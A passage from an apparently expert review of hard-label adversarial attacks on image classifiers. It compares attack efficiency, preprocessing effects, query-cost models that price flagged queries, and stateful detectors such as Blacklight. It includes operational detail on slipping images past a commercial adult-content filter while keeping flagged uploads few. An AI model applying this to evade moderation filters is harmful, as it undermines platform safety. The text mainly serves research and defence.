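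Among the hard-label attacks, CISA had the highest success rate and the lowest mean number of queries in all four settings on ResNet-50. CISA uses a surrogate model, which gives it information that most of the other attacks don't have. Zheng and colleagues see its success as a sign that surrogates are the most promising approach, but the result doesn't show that CISA uses queries better than an attack without a surrogate.

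RayS was the best of the random-search attacks in both targeted and untargeted tests. Its targeted result is surprising because it never succeeded in the targeted tests by Yuan and colleagues. In their benchmark, Zheng and colleagues presumably did not start it from the usual evenly brightened image. They also ran most attacks under both norms, including some designed for only one. A shared codebase makes the conditions equal, but an attack may do poorly in it because of an adaptation its designers never intended.

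BlackboxBench covers attacks published up to 2023, so it does not compare newer methods such as ARS-OPT, TtBA or DPAttack. Duwe and colleagues published a comparison in 2026, but it is not fully independent because the same paper introduced their own attack. In their comparison too, the leading attack varied with the classifier and the query budget.

### What happens before the image reaches the classifier

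Nearly all of these tests submit images directly to a neural network. In practice, a program usually crops, resizes or compresses each image first. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, found that adding one such step can make an attack up to seven times less effective. In their leading example, the mean l2 distance rose from 3.7 to 28.5. Neither tuning the attacks nor running them longer eliminated the difference.

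Preprocessing makes attacks less efficient by causing the classifier to ignore some changes to the image. If it crops the border, changes there add to the size of the perturbation without affecting the label. If it rounds pixel values, many of the small offsets that HopSkipJumpAttack queries round back to the same image, so they return the same label and give the attack no information.

Sitawarin and colleagues corrected for this by building the preprocessing into the attack. For cropping, their version works only on the part of the image that remains. For resizing, it attacks the small image that the network sees and then finds the smallest change to the full-size image that produces the same result. Resizing is a linear operation, so this change can be computed exactly as

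M⁺(x′ − x),

where x is the small source image, x′ is the small adversarial image, M is the matrix that performs the resizing and M⁺ is its pseudo-inverse. For rounding and JPEG compression, the attack applies the preprocessing to its offsets before averaging them, which favours directions that the preprocessing preserves.

The mean l2 distances in the table come from slides that Sitawarin and colleagues prepared for the paper. For comparison, HopSkipJumpAttack reached a mean distance of 3.6 on the same ResNet-18 without preprocessing.

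| Preprocessing | Attack ignores it | Attack accounts for it |
|---|---|---|
| Crop from 256×256 to 224×224 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Resize from 1024×1024 to 224×224 | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Round to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Compression by a neural network | 33.8 | 12.6 |

The earlier accuracy formula predicts the result for resizing. The large image has 1024/224 = 4.57 times as many pixels on each side. Resizing in this test keeps some pixels and ignores the rest, so the normal is zero at every ignored pixel. The cosine between the estimated and true normals is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pixel values, so it falls by a factor of 4.57. On a flat boundary, the distance should grow by the same factor. The measured distances, 16.5 and 3.6, differ by a factor of 4.58.

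Reporting RMSE instead of distance can hide this loss completely. A distance of 16.5 on the large image and a distance of 3.6 on the small one both equal an RMSE of 0.0093, so by RMSE the attack that ignores resizing performs as well as it did on the network alone. Comparing it with the adapted attack, which reaches an RMSE of 0.0021 on the large image, reveals the inefficiency.

With JPEG compression, the adapted attack needed a smaller perturbation than HopSkipJumpAttack did on the network alone. This may be because JPEG rounds its frequency coefficients, so a tiny change to the submitted image can push a coefficient over a rounding threshold and cause a larger change in the image the network receives. A test on the network alone can therefore overstate the full system's robustness as well as understate it.

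In Sitawarin and colleagues' cropping experiments, the ordinary HopSkipJumpAttack reached 4.2, while the versions of the Boundary Attack and Sign-OPT adapted to the cropping reached 4.6 and 5.8 (lower is better). This contradicts their claim that even the least efficient attack that accounts for preprocessing outperforms every attack that ignores it. Cropping removes only a thin border, so a better attack can make up for ignoring the cropping. For resizing, accounting for the preprocessing matters far more than the choice among these attacks.

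Accounting for preprocessing also takes queries when the attacker doesn't know which steps the system uses. Sitawarin and colleagues identify common steps in a few hundred queries, which an attacker needs to do only once per system. If this took 300 queries, it would add 0.3 queries per image over 1,000 test images, but would use 30% of a 1,000-query budget for a single image.

### What a fair comparison must state

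Readers need the following information to judge whether one attack is more efficient than another:

- the classifier's exact weights and its accuracy on unaltered images, with the image size and all preprocessing;
- whether the attack is targeted or untargeted, the norm, and whether submitted pixel values are rounded;
- the number of test images and the rule for choosing them, including target classes;
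- how each attack gets its first adversarial point, and whether the budget includes those queries;
- each attack's search space and other settings, with the images and effort that went into tuning them;
- any surrogate models, pretrained autoencoders or extra photographs;
- results at several budgets and thresholds, with failed attacks included in the query counts;
- the sampling error and, for success rates, the number of images on which only one of the two attacks succeeds.

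The choice of statistic would matter much less if authors published the distance for every image at regular query counts. Readers could then compute means, medians and success rates themselves, and compare two attacks image by image.

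## What a query costs against a deployed system

Comparisons at equal query budgets weight every query equally, which suits researchers who run the classifier on their own computers. But a company that offers a classifier online can charge for each image, limit how many a customer submits, and penalise submissions that its classifier marks as forbidden. Two attacks with the same query count can then incur very different penalties if one has more submissions marked as forbidden.

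### Pricing the two possible answers

An attacker trying to get an adult image past a social network's filter starts from an image the filter blocks and looks for a slightly altered version that it lets through. Each query that the filter still labels as adult is a blocked upload. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr call these flagged queries in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*. A harmless photograph that the filter blocks by mistake is also a flagged query, because only the classifier's label counts.

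Salmani and colleagues put the two kinds of query into one formula:

total cost = N_source · c + N_other,

where N_source is the number of queries that still receive the source label, N_other is the number of all other queries, and c is the cost of a source-label query relative to any other. Setting c = 1 gives the ordinary query count.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested attacks on a commercial detector of adult images, and their results show how c can change a ranking. RayS needed 225 queries to reduce the median perturbation to 32 steps on the 0–255 scale, and 172 of those queries received the source label. A modified version of RayS needed 311 queries, but only 79 received the source label.

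| c | Cost of RayS | Cost of modified RayS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 225 | 311 |
| 2 | 397 | 390 |
| 10 | 1,773 | 1,022 |
| 100 | 17,253 | 8,132 |

The two costs are equal at c ≈ 1.9. Below that, RayS costs less than the modified version, and at c = 100 it costs more than twice as much.

The right value of c depends on the service. A service that sells classifications at a flat price, as this detector did, has c = 1. For social networks, Debenedetti and colleagues estimated c at 1,000 to 10,000, based on the moderation rules that Facebook and Twitter published in 2023. The estimate is rough because these companies reveal little about their filters.

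A constant c is also a simplification, since penalties often come in steps. Salmani and colleagues point out that if a network suspends an account after ten violations and half of an attack's queries are violations, the account lasts for about 20 queries. Almost all of the penalty comes with the tenth violation. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) adds that flagged queries can lead to rate limits, block lists and human review, and that a few hundred are more than enough to alert a defender.

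Raising c can change how two attacks rank even when they have the same share of flagged queries, because a given total cost then allows fewer queries. The table gives median l2 distances that Salmani and colleagues measured on one ImageNet classifier. The query counts are approximate and assume that half the queries receive the source label.

| c | Total cost allowed | Queries this buys | HopSkipJumpAttack | GeoDA |
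|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 6,700 | 2.24 | 2.80 |
| 5 | 15,000 | 5,000 | 2.77 | 3.21 |
| 100 | 150,000 | 3,000 | 4.66 | 4.02 |
| 1,000 | 250,000 | 500 | 23.72 | 10.80 |

GeoDA overtakes HopSkipJumpAttack somewhere between c = 5 and c = 100. It also tends to do better at small budgets when all queries count equally toward the budget, so the smaller number of queries is enough to explain the change in ranking.

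### Why about half of the queries receive the source label

Debenedetti and colleagues counted both kinds of query in untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, treating each photograph's correct class as the forbidden one. The table gives the median number of queries each attack needed to reach a median l2 distance of 10, or a median l-infinity distance of 8 steps on the 0–255 scale.

| Attack | Norm | All queries | Queries given the source label |
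|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | l2 | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| Boundary Attack | l2 | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| Sign-OPT | l2 | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | l2 | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | l-infinity | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| RayS | l-infinity | 328 | 244 (74%) |

When about half of an attack's queries fall on the source side of the boundary, the reason is how the attack collects information. In a binary search, the midpoint is as likely to fall on one side as the other if the crossing is equally likely to be anywhere in the interval. OPT uses 98% of its queries for binary searches. On a flat boundary, half of the random offsets used to estimate a normal also fall on the source side. HopSkipJumpAttack uses over 90% of its queries for single tests, mostly of random offsets.

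The Boundary Attack and RayS have higher shares of queries that receive the source label because they test proposals that usually fail, and a failed proposal receives that label. In RayS, 67% of the single tests and 78% of the distance-search queries received it. The second figure is probably high because a successful flip often shortens the ray only slightly, so most midpoints fall on the source side of the new crossing.

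The count did not include the Triangle Attack, but its share is probably also high, because both queries on each plane it abandons return the source label. Its lead at 1,000 queries might therefore shrink or disappear when c is large, though nobody seems to have measured this.

The four l2 attacks in the table rank in the same order for every c of 1 or more, because those that use fewer queries also receive fewer source labels. The gaps between them do change with c. For example, OPT needs 2.1 times as many queries as the Boundary Attack but only 1.3 times as many source-label queries.

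### Tests on commercial services

Most tests on commercial services are small because the services charge for queries. Wang and colleagues compared attacks on Tencent Cloud's image classifier using 20 images. Within 200 queries, the Triangle Attack succeeded on 17 of the 20 at an RMSE of 0.1 and on 8 at 0.01.

With so few images, these rates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is 62% to 97% for 17 successes out of 20, and 19% to 64% for 8 out of 20. The results are also a weak basis for ranking attacks. At the stricter threshold, SurFree succeeded on 5 images within 200 queries. Even if the Triangle Attack also succeeded on all 5, it did better on only three images, and if the two attacks were equally good, all three would favor the same attack a quarter of the time.

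Wang and colleagues write that the Triangle Attack achieved more within 500 queries than the best competing attack did within 1,000. This claim holds at an RMSE of 0.05 (17 images against GeoDA's 14), but at 0.01 the two attacks tied.

In 2019, Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard tested qFool on Google Cloud Vision, which returns several tags for an image with a score for each. They used only the top tag, and reported two examples but no success rate. After 1,500 queries, the top tag for one picture changed from "dog like mammal" to "hair", at an RMSE of about 0.009. After 500 queries, another changed from "flag" to "sky", at about 0.002. These perturbations are very small, but the new tags may also accurately describe part of each picture. If so, the attack only reordered correct tags, which is a milder failure than a wrong label.

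In a 2023 test on 200 images, Debenedetti and colleagues found the adult-image detector much harder to evade than the open models they had attacked. The median perturbation was 32 steps, which was noticeable and four times the limit they used for ResNet-50. They suspect rounding was the reason, because the service accepts only whole pixel values. With whole values, RayS can't reduce the largest change to a pixel value by less than one step.

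None of these results describes the services as they are in 2026, since companies replace their models and change how they process images. The tests also provide little evidence about services that penalise flagged queries. Debenedetti and colleagues observe that earlier hard-label attacks on real systems targeted services that sell access to a classifier and don't appear to monitor queries for forbidden content.

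### Recognising an attack from stored queries

A defender can also look for attacks by remembering past queries and checking for near-duplicates, which is called stateful detection. An attack has to submit many nearly identical images because it refines one perturbation in small steps. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) found that consecutive attack queries on ImageNet were 20 to 380 times closer together in l2 distance than random pairs of photographs.

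Blacklight stores a short fingerprint of each query because comparing whole images would be too slow. Li and colleagues report that checking one ImageNet photograph against a million others took 23 minutes.

1. **Round.** It rounds the pixel values coarsely, so that very small changes disappear.
2. **Hash.** It takes every run of, for example, 50 neighbouring values and turns each run into a number with a one-way hash function. A secret value known only to the defender goes into the calculation.
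3. **Select.** It keeps 50 of these numbers as the image's fingerprint, always choosing them by the same rule.
4. **Compare.** It flags the query if more than 25 of the 50 numbers match those of any stored fingerprint.

Two nearly identical images share most of their runs and therefore most of their fingerprints. A million fingerprints take up about 2 gigabytes, and the defender clears the store periodically, for example once a day.

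Blacklight detected all five attacks that Li and colleagues tested, after an average of 2 to 48 queries depending on the attack and the dataset. On ImageNet it detected HopSkipJumpAttack after 7 queries, while the median run of that attack needed 12,625 queries to finish. Liu and colleagues, who introduced DPAttack, later found that Blacklight detected at least 95% of runs for each earlier hard-label attack they compared.

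Li and colleagues recommend refusing to answer flagged queries rather than banning the accounts that send them. A ban punishes an innocent user after a false alarm, and an attacker with several accounts can continue from another one. Refusal works only if the detector catches nearly every query. Blacklight flagged 98% of HopSkipJumpAttack's queries on ImageNet, and when it refused flagged queries, none of the five attacks tested succeeded within 100,000 queries.

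False alarms are the main drawback for ordinary users. Blacklight flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test images, which could mean up to 1,000 false alarms for a service that receives a million images a day. The rate could be higher for a fixed security camera, which sends almost the same picture again and again, than for datasets of distinct photographs, which contain few near-duplicates.

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, address this problem with a second check. Their detector groups similar queries, then examines how the classifier's score for one class changes over the group. An attack chooses each query based on earlier answers, so its scores tend to be correlated over time. Lee and colleagues expect the scores of ordinary camera frames to lack this pattern. The defender always sees the scores, so it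 can run this check even if the service returns only labels.

Lee and colleagues hid the first 50 queries of each attack among thousands of ordinary photographs and camera frames. The table gives averages over five attacks. "Tuned" means they adjusted Blacklight's settings to maximise its accuracy on this task.

| Detector | Attack queries found, CIFAR-10 | Attack queries found, ImageNet | False share of alarms, CIFAR-10 | False share of alarms, ImageNet |
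|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default | 97% | 91% | 31% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned | 67% | 54% | 0% | 0% |
| Lee and colleagues | 100% | 100% | 0% | 6% |

Tuning removed Blacklight's false alarms but made it miss a third to a half of the attack queries. The second check removed most of the false alarms without that loss in detection. Shuffling the camera frames may have made the task easier, since it destroys any natural trend in their scores. However, the new detector raised no false alarms in a separate test on 100 sequences of successive frames.

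The second check slows detection because it needs at least 15 similar queries. On average, the detector identified an attack within about 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is close to the 50 queries that each attack contributed, so longer sequences would better show how much the delay varies.

Some attacks have avoided stateful detectors, including Blacklight.

### Setting a query limit from published curves

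A defender might set a query limit where an attack's published success rate is still low, but that point depends on how large a perturbation can be and still count as a successful attack. On Tencent's service, a limit of 200 queries instead of 1,000 would have cut the Triangle Attack's successes from 13 images to 8 at an RMSE threshold of 0.01, but would have prevented none of its 17 successes at a threshold of 0.1.

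The defender should also use the best known attack at each query limit and leave a margin for better ones. A limit of 20 queries would have looked safe when ADBA's success rate on ResNet-50 was 3.5%, until DPAttack reached 39.5%. Even a low rate may be too high if the attacker doesn't care which image gets through. Such an attacker would need about 29 images on average for one success at 3.5%, and between two and three at 39.5%. Curves measured on the defender's complete system, including its preprocessing, are a better guide than published ones.

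A query limit's effect depends as much on which uploads it counts as on its size. A cap of 20 uploads per account would be impractical on a social network where people post all day, and an attacker could evade it by spreading queries over several accounts. A cap on near-duplicates affects far fewer users and can apply across accounts, but it requires stateful detection. The relevant measure is then the attack's success rate at the number of queries it can make before detection. At 50 queries, DPAttack had succeeded on 55% of photographs. Lee and colleagues did not test their detector on DPAttack, but if the detector needed its usual 45 queries, it would catch the attack too late for many of those images.

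A service can also cap flagged submissions. A cap of 100 would allow about 200 queries for an attack that receives the source label half the time, but only about 135 for RayS, which received it 74% of the time on ResNet-50. On the adult-image detector, the same cap would have stopped a typical RayS run, which needed 172 flagged queries, but not the modified version, which needed 79. A curve plotted against total queries doesn't show this difference, so Debenedetti and colleagues recommend that researchers report both total and flagged queries.
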